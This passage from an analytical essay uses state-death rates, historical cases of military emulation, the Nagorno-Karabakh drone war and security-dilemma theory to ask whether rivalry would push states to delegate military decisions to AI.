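These death rates let us estimate how long elimination would take to spread AI delegation. Suppose 10% of states let AI make a certain decision. Their annual advantage, *s*, is the fraction by which the ratio of delegating states to other states grows each year. The ratio starts at 1 to 9. For delegating states to make up 90%, it must reach 9 to 1, an 81-fold increase. With continuous growth, this takes ln(81)/*s*, or about 4.39/*s*, years.

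Fazal's figures give a rough death rate for the formula. A third of today's total of a little over 190 states is about 64, and one death every three years among 64 states is about 0.5% a year. Her other figure, that a quarter of states died violently between 1816 and 1945, would mean about 0.2% a year if every state had existed for the whole period. Many existed for less time, so the true rate was higher. A value between the two, such as 0.4%, is reasonable. If delegation halved a state's risk of death, which would be a very large effect, *s* would be 0.2%.

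The rate of violent state death since 1945 works out to about 0.03% a year, which is 6% of the earlier 0.5%. A direct count gives a similar rate, about 0.04% a year from 1946 to 2022, if South Vietnam, Kuwait, Afghanistan and Iraq all count as violent deaths and the world had 140 states on average.

| Assumption | Annual advantage *s* | Years to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate of 0.4%, halved by delegation | 0.2% | about 2,200 |
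| Rate before 1945 (0.5%), halved | 0.25% | about 1,800 |
| Rate of 1%, if the usual list misses many deaths, halved | 0.5% | about 880 |
| Rate since 1945 (0.03%), halved | 0.015% | about 29,000 |
| Delegating states grow 2 percentage points faster a year | 2% | about 220 |

Even these figures overstate the effect of elimination. If no new states formed, then at a death rate of 0.4% almost all of an initial 200 states would be gone long before the 2,200 years were up, and on average fewer than one would be left at the end. The process could finish only if new states kept forming and adopted delegation in the same proportion as the survivors. The return of conquered states would slow it further.

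Delegation wouldn't spread much faster if it were more effective, either. It can at most reduce a state's own risk of elimination to zero, so the advantage it gives through elimination can't exceed the death rate of non-delegating states. At the pre-1945 rate, delegation would take almost 900 years to spread even if it protected states completely. For it to spread in 20 years, *s* would have to be about 22%. Roughly one in five non-delegating states would then have to die every year, which in today's world means more than thirty in the first year.

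The last row of the table shows the effect of faster economic growth instead of a lower death rate. If the economies of delegating states grew faster, their share of world output would rise and that of other states would fall, even if no state died. An advantage of two percentage points is large, enough to double one country's output relative to another's in about 35 years. It works roughly ten times as fast as halving the death rate did before 1945, or could at a death rate of 0.4%, but the change shown in the table would still take 220 years, slightly longer than the time since 1816.

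All of these estimates assume that the advantage stays constant and that states are destroyed one at a time. AI could make both assumptions false. A country whose automated forces could defeat any opponent might conquer many states within a few years, as Germany did from 1938 to 1941, and past averages would be a poor guide to that. But a forecast of such conquests would depend on a claim about how powerful AI will become, because the record of state death since 1816 doesn't support it.

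## What happened to states that fell behind militarily

Rivals rarely destroy weak states, so if military competition can force states to delegate decisions, it probably does so by making weak states lose land, money or independence. We have to look at particular countries to judge how much they lose and how soon.

This section compares seven states that each faced foreign forces better armed or better organized than their own. The comparison covers what each state lacked, when the gap became visible, when the state first lost something because of it, whether it reformed, and what became of it. "Visible" means plain to the state's own government, though foreigners sometimes noticed much earlier. Lord Macartney, who led a British embassy to China in 1793, wrote that a few frigates could destroy the country's coastal shipping within weeks. China's rulers learned how weak they were at sea almost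 fifty years later, in the First Opium War.

| State | What it lacked | Gap visible | First loss | Main reforms | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland-Lithuania | A large army and the taxes to pay for it | 1717 | 1772: about 30% of its land | 1788–91 | Extinct in 1795, after 78 years |
| Ottoman Empire | An army drilled on the European model, and steady revenue | 1774 | 1774: Crimea | 1826–76 | Foreign creditors collected some of its taxes from 1881; the empire ended in 1922, after 148 years |
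| Egypt | The industry and navy to resist a great power | 1840 | 1840: Syria | 1820s–1870s | British occupation in 1882, after 42 years |
| Qing China | Steam warships, modern guns, central control of its forces | 1842 | 1842: Hong Kong, an indemnity, trading rights | 1861–1911 | Foreign troops in the capital and a huge indemnity in 1901, after 59 years; the state survived |
| Japan | Steam warships and a national army | 1853 | 1858: control of tariffs and legal power over foreigners | From 1868 | A great power by 1905; full control of tariffs again in 1911 |
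| Siam | Gunboats and a modern army | 1855 | 1855: control of tariffs and legal power over British subjects | 1870s–1910 | Lost Laos in 1893, after 38 years; stayed independent |
| Ethiopia | Modern guns, and later aircraft | 1868 | 1868: a war against Britain, but no land | 1870s–1890s | Beat Italy in 1896; Italian occupation from 1936 to 1941, after 68 years |

### The price of falling behind

Poland-Lithuania is the only one of the seven whose neighbours divided up all of its territory. In 1717, with Russian troops close by, its parliament accepted a limit of 24,000 soldiers without debate, while the neighbouring powers kept armies several times as large. Any single deputy could block legislation, which made it very hard to raise taxes. Even so, the first partition did not come until 1772, 55 years after the limit was accepted, partly because Russia already had so much influence over Polish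 politics that it had little to gain from sharing the country with Prussia and Austria.

Poland-Lithuania lost more than four million inhabitants in that partition, and its politicians then began to reform the state. The parliament that met in 1788 voted for an army of 100,000, and the constitution of 1791 abolished the rule that let a single deputy veto legislation. Some nobles who opposed the constitution asked Russia for help, and in 1792 Russia invaded with about 98,000 men against 70,000. Two more partitions ended the state within three years. The reforms may have hastened its end, since its neighbours did not want a stronger Poland. A state that is visibly catching up gives its rivals a reason to attack before it succeeds, and a weak country that hurried to automate its forces could face the same danger.

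Trying to keep up militarily hurt Egypt. Muhammad Ali, who governed it for the Ottoman sultan from 1805, conscripted peasants, hired French officers and built arms factories. His army beat the sultan's in 1832 and 1839. Then Britain and its allies drove him out of Syria, and the settlement of 1841 limited his army to 18,000 men. His successors borrowed heavily in Europe to pay for railways, canals, palaces and an army that lost to Ethiopia in 1875 and 1876. When Egypt stopped paying its creditors, British and French officials took charge of its finances, and Britain occupied the country six years later. The Ottomans also borrowed abroad, starting in 1854 during the Crimean War. They defaulted in 1875 and had to let a body run by their creditors collect some of their taxes. Both states lost some of the independence that modernization was supposed to protect, though much of the borrowed money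 didn't go to their armies.

China lost ports, territory and silver. From 1861 its officials built arsenals and shipyards, and by the 1880s they had a large modern fleet, which Japan destroyed in the war of 1894–95. China owed Japan 200 million taels of silver after that war, and owed a group of foreign powers 450 million more after the Boxer uprising. These defeats ruined the dynasty, which fell in 1912, but the state survived as a republic that kept most of the empire's territory. Rulers may care more about staying in power than about the survival of the state, so military weakness can put pressure on them even when their country is likely to survive.

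Siam stayed independent by giving up land at its edges. Britain held Burma to the west and France held Indochina to the east, and in 1896 the two agreed to leave Siam's central river basin alone. Siam's position between rivals helped save it, although a similar position had helped doom Poland. Ethiopia was lucky at first, because the British force that defeated Emperor Tewodros at his fortress in 1868 then went home. Later emperors bought modern rifles and artillery, and Menelik II used them to beat an Italian army at Adwa. But Ethiopia fell behind again. When Italy returned in 1935, it brought bombers and poison gas, and Ethiopia had almost no aircraft.

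Japan suffered least. Its reforms worked better than China's, partly because its new government first broke the power of the regional lords and samurai who could have obstructed the reforms.

In five of the seven cases, the government discovered the gap by losing something. Excluding Japan, the heaviest loss came 38 to 148 years after the gap became visible, with a median of a little over 60 years. Some of the dates are debatable. China had already ceded about a million square kilometres to Russia by 1860, and if that counts as its heaviest loss, the median falls to 55. On either count, the heaviest loss usually came under a successor of the ruler who had ignored the gap.

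This weakens the third link in the argument for delegation, that losses must come early enough to make a state change. But the link still holds, because small early losses often led states to change when the large ones came too late to do so. Japan began to remake its government 10 years after the treaties of 1858, and China built its first modern arsenals about 20 years after losing Hong Kong. All seven states tried to reform. The pressure from military rivalry was real, but it worked over decades and left them a good deal of choice about what to change.

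### Why these cases mislead

We can't estimate from these seven cases how often falling behind leads to disaster. Historians write about Poland's end and Japan's escape because both were dramatic. There is much less to write about a state that lagged for a century without being attacked. To estimate the risk, a researcher would also have to count the states that survived, as Fazal did for state death.

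Hindsight also affects when we say a state fell behind. The Ottomans lost most of Hungary in 1699, but in 1739 they beat Austria and regained Belgrade. Someone writing in 1740 could reasonably have called that a recovery. If the Ottomans fell behind in 1699 rather than 1774, their empire lasted another 223 years rather than 148.

The list may also leave out too many states that lost their independence. Ranjit Singh, who ruled the Punjab until 1839, hired French and Italian officers and built one of the best armies in Asia, yet Britain annexed his kingdom ten years after he died. Burma fought Britain three times and lost its independence by 1886, while neighbouring Siam remained independent. A list of famous modernizers can easily omit states like the Punjab and Burma, so it could be biased in either direction.

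### Leaving the competition, and leading it

Some states stopped trying to keep up and did well. Rendall points out that Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all dropped out of great-power competition and survived while stronger states collapsed. Sweden lost its eastern Baltic provinces in 1721 and Finland in 1809, and has not fought a war of its own since 1814. Rendall contrasts it with Prussia, which kept competing and became the core of Germany. In 1911 the head of the German general staff, the younger Moltke, complained that without a firmer foreign policy Germany might as well live under Japan's protection, make money and "develop into ninnies". Germany's two attempts to dominate Europe ended with foreign armies occupying the whole country in 1945 and partitioning it.

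States that dropped out of military competition suffered losses too. Spain lost most of its American empire in the 1820s and nearly all the rest in 1898. Portugal lost Brazil in 1822. Napoleon annexed the Netherlands in 1810 and Germany occupied it in 1940, and both times it regained its independence because other countries won the war. A state that stops competing depends on its geography and on what stronger states want. A small country with a powerful ally could probably accept that dependence and keep people, rather than AI, in charge of its armed forces, but its ally might not be able to do the same.

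Military excellence didn't guarantee safety either. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, and Japan overran much of South-East Asia in a few months from December 1941. By 1945 both had surrendered to a coalition with far greater resources. Their leaders had chosen wars they couldn't win, even with armed forces that were very good at winning battles. AI that sped up decisions in battle would not have corrected that mistake, and might have encouraged it by making a quick victory look more likely.

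### Did better armies win Europe its empires?

The *military revolution* thesis describes a famous example of military competition spreading a practice. It holds that constant warfare in early modern Europe produced better guns, disciplined infantry, larger armies and states able to pay for them, and that Europeans then used these advantages to conquer other continents. If so, competition strengthened the states that took part in it and left those that hadn't vulnerable to conquest.

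Jason Sharman, a political scientist at Cambridge, rejects this account in his book *Empires of the Weak* (2019). In Asia, Africa and the Americas, Europeans mostly fought with tiny expeditions, unlike the huge armies in Europe that were supposed to have made them strong. They almost never used those armies' tactics, in which pikemen protected massed musketeers. In his article *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman attributes Europeans' early expansion to their ability to win local allies and, above all, to their deference to powerful non-Western rulers, who let them trade in much of Asia.

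Europeans also lost many of these wars. The Omanis, for example, took Mombasa from Portugal in 1698. Sharman adds that opponents who used irregular tactics often caused the invaders more trouble than those who copied European methods, and that copying could even make a state easier to conquer. If he is right, the best response to a rival's new way of fighting may be to fight differently. Armed forces facing an automated enemy might do better to hide from its sensors, deceive them or jam its communications than to automate their own command.

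The obvious objection to Sharman is the nineteenth century. By 1914 Europeans had at some time controlled 84% of the globe, according to Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). Hoffman finds that Japan was the only non-European power besides the United States that dared to stand up to European armies and navies, and Japan was borrowing European technology. Most of the losses in the table also date from this period. Sharman accepts that Europe had a military advantage after the Industrial Revolution, but he calls the decades of European dominance exceptional and notes that the empires later fell. Even so, defeated states could wait decades for independence. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, recognized its independence only in 1922, and kept troops there for decades more.

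Europeans also had some important advantages before industrialization. In the British East India Company's wars, money and organization mattered at least as much as weapons. By the 1790s the Company had more revenue than any other power in India. It could also rely on British command of the sea against Mysore, a southern Indian kingdom whose rulers had tried to build a navy.

Sharman seems to be right about the first centuries of European expansion, and his critics about the industrial era. Distance, numbers and local allies could offset a modest advantage in fighting, but they rarely offset factories, railways and steamships. Whether refusing to delegate decisions to AI would harm states as much as refusing to industrialize therefore depends on how large an advantage delegation gives. The industrial powers' advantage came from their whole economies, not from how their officers made decisions.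 If AI transforms production in the same way, a state without it could fall just as far behind. But a state could use AI in its factories and laboratories while officers still commanded its forces.

### Armenia, Azerbaijan and the drones

A more recent case shows that the penalty for falling behind can come much faster. In the early 1990s, Armenian forces won control of Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region inside Azerbaijan's recognized borders, and land around it. In 2000, Armenia spent $152 million on defence and Azerbaijan spent $141 million. By 2020, after years of growth helped by natural gas, Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion and Armenia $638 million.

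*Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Hecht, 2022) reports that Azerbaijan had used Israeli-made drones that explode on their targets in skirmishes since 2016. Armenia's commanders believed they could cope with them. After four days of fighting in July 2020, an Armenian general said that his forces had destroyed more than a dozen. Azerbaijan attacked that September, also using the Turkish TB2, a drone that fires missiles from several kilometres away. Armenia was heavily defeated in 44 days, only four years after the first warning. According to CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, the war ended in a truce brokered by Moscow, under which Armenia gave up a large amount of territory and some 2,000 Russian peacekeepers moved in.

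Many commentators credited the drones with the victory. Hecht tested this by comparing the Azerbaijani president's list of Armenian equipment his forces had destroyed with photographs and videos of destroyed equipment collected by Oryx, an independent research team. The images cover nearly 60% of the losses on the list, and drones caused 75% of the losses shown. If the list is accurate, the images alone show that drones destroyed almost 45% of the total (just under 0.60 × 0.75). If drones caused the same proportion of the losses without images, their share of the total would be 75%. That is probably too high, because drones film their own strikes and artillery usually doesn't.

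Hecht concludes that Azerbaijan couldn't have succeeded without its drones but that they did not win the war alone. Even the higher estimate works out at only about 22 pieces of equipment a day, and the confirmed cases at 13. Armenia's dead and missing numbered almost 4,000. Azerbaijan admitted to at least 2,900 dead, so its army still did considerable fighting.

The fighting for the city of Shusha, which decided the war, supports him. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to reach it. Fog then kept the drones from helping, so they fought some 2,000 defenders in the streets with rockets, portable missiles and artillery support. Armenia accepted the truce soon after the city fell.

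Drones did much worse against a better-defended enemy. In Libya, the government in Tripoli lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020, many of them TB2s, and they became useful only after Turkey sent air defences, electronic jammers and skilled crews. Most of Armenia's air defences, by contrast, were old Soviet systems that either couldn't detect small drones or couldn't reach them. Hecht thinks Armenia had only about six launchers of the one type that threatened the drones. Azerbaijan also flew old crop-dusting planes by remote control as bait to get Armenian crews to switch on their radars and reveal where they were. Azerbaijan won because it had money, a capable ally and better preparation, and it used these advantages to most effect through drones.

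The 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war is weak evidence that rivalry forces states to delegate decisions to AI, because people flew Azerbaijan's TB2 drones remotely and chose what to attack. Armenia suffered because it lacked suitable air defences and misjudged a threat it had already seen, not because it kept humans in command.

Drones explain even less of what happened in 2023. Azerbaijan blockaded what remained of Nagorno-Karabakh for nine months and attacked on 19 September. Russia, which was supposed to keep the peace, was fighting in Ukraine, and Armenia did not send its army. The American research institute FPRI (2024) reports that the peacekeepers didn't intervene and that the region's leaders gave in within 24 hours. On 28 September they decreed that their government would "cease to exist" by January, according to Crisis Group's *Responding to the Humanitarian Catastrophe in Nagorno-Karabakh*.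 They later annulled the decree, but by then they had no territory to govern. More than 100,000 people, nearly the whole population, fled to Armenia within two weeks, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Refugees from Nagorno-Karabakh Face Uncertain Future One Year After Fleeing to Armenia*.

No state had ever recognized Nagorno-Karabakh, so its fall does not count as a state death by the usual definition, but thirty years of self-rule there ended in a day. Armenia survived, but its defeat still limits its choices. Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled a peace agreement in August 2025, but Azerbaijan refuses to sign it while the preamble to Armenia's constitution refers to a document that calls for unification with Karabakh. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan has proposed a constitution without that reference and offered to resign if voters reject it, according to Daily Sabah's *Armenia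 takes major step for peace with Azerbaijan*.

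## How military practices spread by copying

Armies outside the war over Nagorno-Karabakh could watch Azerbaijan's videos of its drone strikes, and many could order similar drones. A practice can spread this way without any state losing a war for lack of it. RealClearWorld's *Emulation and Military Change in Russia* (2020) examines the reforms Russia began after its 2008 war with Georgia. It uses the scholars Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff's definition of military emulation as "importing new tools and ways of war through imitation of other military organizations". An army can import equipment without the methods that go with it, or methods without the equipment.

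Copying usually starts when others see one state win a war. Another state, often one that fears a neighbour, tries to work out what the winner did differently. It buys the winner's weapons or hires the winner's officers as instructors, then reorganizes its own forces. This can happen within a few years, whereas elimination changes practices only as states cease to exist.

### The Prussian model in South America

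In 1870–71 Prussia and its German allies defeated France, whose army South American officers had admired. Resende-Santos (2007), in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army*, used archives to study how Argentina, Brazil and Chile responded. He wanted to extend Waltz's theory to explain why countries imitate each other's armies. He identified what distinguished the German and French systems, mainly their methods of conscription and their general staffs (the trained officers who plan for war in peacetime), then looked for the same features in South America. All three countries had seen the same Prussian victory, so it can't explain why they copied Prussia's army at different times. His main explanation is the threat each country saw in the other two.

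Chile copied the Prussian army before its neighbours did. It had taken land from Bolivia and Peru in the War of the Pacific, and before that war ended its government feared another with Argentina. In 1885 it hired a Prussian captain, Emil Körner, who rebuilt its officer training. Chile bought 100,000 German rifles in the 1890s, sent 130 officers to Germany between 1895 and 1913, and introduced conscription in 1900. Resende-Santos's chapter *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914* describes this as a wholesale import of the Prussian army that set the standard for Chile's neighbours.

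Argentina waited about a decade, though it was one of the richest countries in the world. Its economy grew by an estimated 5% a year from 1870 to 1914, and Resende-Santos's chapter *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930* concludes that lack of money didn't cause the delay. By 1896 the war minister was warning that Argentina could no longer improvise armies. Many Argentines distrusted Germany because of its ties to Chile, according to Andrew Kirkendall's review of Resende-Santos's book, quoted in the blog post *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (Far Outliers, 2009). Argentina still hired German instructors, as Chile had. Their mission arrived in 1899, and conscription followed in 1901, a year after Chile's.

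Brazil was the slowest to copy, and threats explain its delay less well. Its first two presidents after 1889 were soldiers who knew how weak the army was. But civilian politicians distrusted the military, and the national government was too weak to impose conscription on the states, some of which had militias better trained than the federal army.

Chile, Peru, Argentina and Bolivia all hired European military missions between 1885 and 1905, which allows a rough estimate of how fast copying spreads a practice. If one of South America's ten main countries had such a mission at the start and four had one at the end, the ratio of adopters to others rose sixfold in 20 years, from 1:9 to 4:6, or about 9% a year. At that rate, the share of countries with missions would rise from 10% to 90% in about 49 years. The same change would take about 1,800 years if it depended on states being eliminated at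 the pre-1945 rate. South America is a famous case of copying, so the estimate shows how fast copying can be rather than how fast it usually is. It also counts different kinds of missions. Peru and Bolivia began with French instructors, though France had itself copied Prussia after losing a war to it. Colombia, Ecuador and Venezuela later learned Prussian methods from Chileans.

Rivalry wasn't the only cause of these military reforms. *Reining in Rebellion*, an article on political violence in South America from 1830 to 1929, traces the new armies to both the threat of war and an export boom that paid for them. Garay's *Germanización y Fuerzas Armadas* treats the Prussian reforms in Chile and Argentina as part of a wider modernization of the state. The new armies also protected governments from revolt. Large revolts led by people outside the state fell from 22 a decade in the nineteenth century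 to nine a decade in the early twentieth, because rebels had little chance against a professional army. A government could therefore have had good reason to keep its new army even if no neighbour ever attacked.

### Choosing the lesson of a victory

Barry Posen, a realist, argued in 1993 that competition also spread the mass army in Europe. Revolutionary France could field very large forces and replace their losses because its soldiers believed in the cause. Its rivals had to match those numbers, and they promoted nationalism so that their own conscripts would fight as willingly. *War and Nationalism* (2015) quotes his view that the first mass army "depended ultimately upon a political revolution". Kings who copied the army therefore had to accept some of the politics behind it, which they had reason to fear.

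Avant (2000), in *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies*, asks why European states stopped hiring foreign soldiers and staffed their armies with citizens. She argues that reform was most likely when two conditions held together. The state had suffered a shock, usually a defeat, and its ruling elite was divided or indifferent about the changes reformers wanted. Her cases fit this well:

| Country and period | Shock | Ruling elite on military questions | Result |
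|---|---|---|---|
| France before the Revolution | Defeat in the Seven Years War | Divided | Reform |
| Prussia before 1806 | None | Divided | Plans, but no reform |
| Prussia after 1806 | Defeat by France at Jena and Auerstedt | Divided | Reform |
| Britain after the American Revolution | Defeat | United | Little reform |
| Britain after the Napoleonic Wars | None | United | No reform |
| Britain in the 1870s | Failures in the Crimean War and the Indian Mutiny | Divided | Reform |

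Prussia could have drawn more than one lesson from its defeat at Auerstedt, where its army outnumbered the French by almost two to one. The Prussians had a hesitant commander, princes who each insisted on a separate command, and a king who refused to use spies. Prussia could reasonably have responded with better generals and a smaller, better-trained army that still hired foreigners, and conservative officers argued for much of this. Britain fought well against Napoleon with many foreign soldiers. But the Prussian reformers wanted a new relationship between citizens and the state, and they won the argument, helped by the fact that French citizen-soldiers had won the battle. When Prussia later won wars, its army became the model for other states.

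By the 1870s British politicians were debating how to adapt the model of a citizen army, no longer whether to have one. They adopted short periods of service, so that trained men would be available for recall, but kept voluntary enlistment. The reforms also had to save money, because the Liberal government had promised they would.

Avant has good evidence that domestic politics decided when each country changed. Her claim that small professional armies with foreign recruits might have become the European standard if Prussian politics had gone differently is weaker, because nobody can observe that history. She also has only six cases, from three countries, and it is easier to see that an elite was divided once you know that it gave way. Defeat doesn't seem to be necessary for copying. Chile and Argentina copied Prussia after wars they had won, partly because they had seen in those wars how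 poor their armies were.

States may also change in the same direction without copying each other. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* uses data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and finds little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point in the size of armies. It attributes mass armies to the railway, which let states move and supply far more men. This weakens Posen's account more than Avant's, because Avant explains who served rather than how many. Likewise, if two countries use AI in similar ways, that may only show that both got access to the same technology.

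Armed forces trying to learn from a war fought with AI will face the same difficulty the Prussians did. An officer who already wanted drones could cite Azerbaijan's victory in 2020, regardless of what else contributed to it.

### Money and organization

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) explains why some military innovations spread widely and others hardly spread at all. Under its *adoption-capacity theory*, a state that wants to adopt an innovation needs enough money to buy or build it, and the amount depends largely on the cost per unit. Its armed forces must also be able to change how they recruit, train and operate. A state that can't meet both requirements has other options, including countering the innovation, forming alliances and moving towards neutrality, according to the dissertation on which the book is based.

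Aircraft carriers are expensive, and a navy that buys one must also learn to launch and recover aircraft at sea, protect the carrier with other ships and keep the whole group supplied. According to Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, more navies acquired carriers than learned to practise carrier warfare. Most navies preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, which cost less and required less change. The Soviet Union had money and naval experts but never built a carrier to match the American ones. Another review, Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, attributes this failure partly to the demands of organizing a carrier fleet.

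Horowitz uses suicide bombing as an example of a practice that is cheap but organizationally difficult to adopt. Older groups that had succeeded with other methods, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did. Groups with many levels of decision-making and many people who could veto a change found it harder to switch.

Delegating decisions to AI probably belongs in this category. Once an army has the software, letting it decide costs little extra money but changes who has authority and what officers are for. If so, Horowitz's theory implies that large, established armed forces will buy AI early but delegate decisions to it later than newer or more loosely organized forces. A weakness of the theory is that people may infer that an organization couldn't change from the fact that it didn't. Horowitz partly avoids this by using signs that are visible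 beforehand, such as an organization's age.

Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, argues that a threatened state has an incentive to copy the leading powers or counter them with innovations of its own, but can do only what it has the money and people to carry out. He calls the ability to extract and mobilize these resources *state power*, and argues that it depends on a state's institutions and on nationalism and ideology. He illustrates the argument with China, France, Britain, Japan, Prussia and the United States over three hundred years. The argument also fits Brazil, where the national government knew what it wanted to copy but couldn't make the country's individual states supply the conscripts.

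A weak state usually fails to copy a new military practice because it can't raise the people the practice requires. AI could partly reverse this, because keeping humans in charge of many fast decisions also requires trained people, and a state short of them might delegate those decisions to AI. It would then delegate more than the richer state it was imitating.

### Copying what looks modern

States copy each other to fight better, but they may also copy what other states treat as normal. This second kind of copying is socialization in a narrow sense, which excludes the imitation of winners that Waltz describes. The sociologist John Meyer and his colleagues argue that states resemble each other because a shared world culture defines what a proper state has. They imagine that if explorers discovered an unknown society on an island, it would soon acquire a government with the usual ministries,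 even if the islanders had managed well without them.

Farrell applied this idea to armies. Ireland fought Britain with guerrillas and, once independent, built a small conventional army along British lines. That army could not have stopped a British invasion, and Farrell argues that guerrilla methods suited Ireland's situation and budget better. Its leaders built the kind of army they thought a respectable state should have. *Following the Leader* describes something similar in alliances, where minor allies copy the dominant type of pact to raise their standing and pay little attention to their own circumstances. Avant cites Eyre and Suchman for cases in which copying seriously damaged a state's security.

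The same reform can have both motives. Chile bought German artillery, which made its army more dangerous, but it also put its soldiers in German spiked helmets that didn't help them fight.

Researchers can still tell the two accounts apart by looking at which states copy first and what they copy. If states copy to compete, those with dangerous neighbours should copy early, as Chile did, and safe states should copy later or not at all. If they copy to look modern, the practice should spread through contacts such as shared academies and foreign advisers, and safe states should adopt it about as early as threatened ones. A state worried about fighting will also spend on ammunition and realistic training, and will change foreign methods that don't suit its terrain or its enemies, while one worried about appearances may copy only the headquarters, uniforms and parades.

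Another good test is whether states stop copying an army after it loses a war. South American armies turned from France to Prussia as their model after Prussia defeated France in 1871, which supports the competitive account. But Peru hired French instructors in 1895, perhaps because Germans were already training its enemy. Ministers' statements are weaker evidence, since national security is the respectable reason to give for buying weapons, whether or not competition is the real motive.

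### Drone forces and planning software

Ukraine made its drone units a separate branch of its armed forces, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in 2024. That December, Russia's defence minister announced that Russia would create a similar branch. Competition is the natural explanation, because the two armies were fighting every day and each could see what the other's drones were doing. But not every drone force is a copy of Ukraine's. South Korea set up its Drone Operations Command in 2023, before Ukraine had a separate branch, in response to North Korean drones that had crossed into its airspace.

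If a country far from any war creates a drone command and gives it money, recruits and flying time taken from older branches, the government probably expects to fight with it. If the command has a commander and a badge but few crews, it looks more like socialization. Horowitz's theory predicts that many states will acquire drones, since small ones are cheap, but that far fewer will use them as well as Ukraine does. Some will instead spend on countermeasures, such as jammers and guns, just as most navies chose to counter carriers rather than build them.

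AI planning tools, which sort intelligence, suggest targets or draft plans for a staff, should spread less by copying than drones do, because copying requires a success that others can see. Any foreign officer can watch a video of a drone strike, but a good plan leaves no such record, and an outsider can't tell how much of it came from software. The pressure to buy these tools probably comes more from allies, sellers and fear of adopting them late. When NATO bought a version of the American Maven system in 2025, it also had a practical reason that had little to do with rivalry or fashion, which was that allied headquarters work better together if they use compatible software.

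### Copying the tool without the delegation

A state that copies a rival's drones or planning software doesn't necessarily delegate as much to them as the rival does. Other countries acquired aircraft carriers without mastering carrier warfare, and Britain adopted much of the Prussian military system without conscription. Rules about which decisions need human approval are even easier to leave out, because foreign observers can hardly see them. Film of a tank being destroyed, for example, doesn't show whether a pilot or software chose the target. Governments also have reasons to misdescribe their rules, either to reassure the public that humans are in charge or to convince an enemy that their forces react instantly.

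How a state acquires the practice should therefore affect how much it delegates. Körner and his colleagues taught Chilean officers how to run an army, and instructors from an army that delegates a lot to AI could pass on that habit in the same way. A state that only buys the equipment can write its own rules for using it, within the limits of the design. One operator controlling fifty drones at once can't approve each movement, so a state that buys such a swarm has to accept a good deal of delegation. With planning software, an officer can still read and sign every plan, so two armies could give the same program very different authority.

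Two armies may delegate the same decision without one having copied the other. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so any force whose drones face jamming has a reason to let them finish an attack by themselves. An army that copies from a distance may misunderstand a victory and delegate more than the winner did. For example, a general might take Azerbaijan's victory in 2020 as proof that weapons should choose their own targets, although the crews of Azerbaijan's TB2 drones hadn't let the drones do so.

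## Adopting out of fear: the security dilemma

States usually copy a weapon or method after someone else has won with it. But a state can also adopt one before anyone has won with it, because it fears what will happen if a rival adopts it first. Political scientists usually explain this fear with the *security dilemma*, in which measures one state takes to protect itself make others less secure and lead them to respond.

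The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. It can arise even when no state wants a war. Each government knows its own intentions but has to guess its neighbours', and no higher authority can protect it if it guesses wrong, so it arms. Its neighbours can see the weapons but not the intentions behind them, so they arm too, which leaves all of them poorer and no safer than before.

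### Jervis's four situations

Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the severity of this fear depends mainly on two things.

The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, which depends on cost and timing. If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with less than a dollar of its own, defence has the advantage and both sides can afford to protect themselves. But if whoever attacks first is likely to win, even a peaceful government has a reason to attack first.

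The second is whether other states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. If states that only want safety can build fortresses, which can't be used to invade, a state that builds offensive forces instead reveals that it wants more than safety.

| | Defence has the advantage | Offence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others can tell defence from offence** | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone | No dilemma, but aggression may pay; preparations for it give warning |
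| **Others can't tell** | A dilemma, though states can still make themselves safe at a bearable cost | Most dangerous: arming for safety looks like preparing to attack, and waiting is risky |

Military AI can help either the attacker or the defender, depending on its use. Software that shoots down incoming missiles helps the defender. Swarms too large for human defenders to handle, like those Scharre describes, would help the attacker, at least until somebody found a cheap way to destroy them. Speed could help either side. It might let one side wreck the other's command network before anyone there could react, which would reward striking first, or let the defender respond before the attack had done much damage.

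The second variable is easier to judge. A drone that guards a border can usually cross it, and a program that plans a defence can also plan an invasion. Most military AI therefore belongs in the bottom row of the table. Its column depends on how well attackers and defenders use it.

Governments may also misjudge whether AI favours attack or defence. Before 1914 most European general staffs believed that attack had the advantage and planned accordingly, but machine guns and trenches favoured the defence for most of the First World War. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays on a contest to build AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. In one essay, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe such a system can do, whether or not they are right. A government could attack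 to stop a rival from getting a capability that nobody was close to having.

### Why a rival can't see who decides

Delegation adds a difficulty that Jervis didn't have to consider. Even if a state knows exactly what its rival's weapons are for, it might not know whether people or software control them.

The rule that a drone may attack only after an operator approves can be a single check in its software, which makes the program wait for the operator's message before it releases a weapon. Without touching the aircraft, an engineer can delete the check or change it so that the drone attacks unless the operator objects within five seconds. The drone would look the same in satellite images and to a spy standing next to it. It is just as hard to tell from outside a command post whether the officers at its screens are choosing each target or watching a program choose.

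Inspections wouldn't help much. An aircraft's software could be changed after an inspector had read it, and few armed forces would let a rival read it at all, since the code could reveal how to defeat the weapon. Fujimoto and Benz compare this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside but carried different warheads, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent physical measurement. Researchers are trying to work out what a neural network does from its internal parts, but their methods don't yet give conclusive answers.

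Better methods of that kind wouldn't settle the question of delegation, because human approval is part of how an army uses a model. Two armies could run the same model, with only one requiring a person to approve its decisions.

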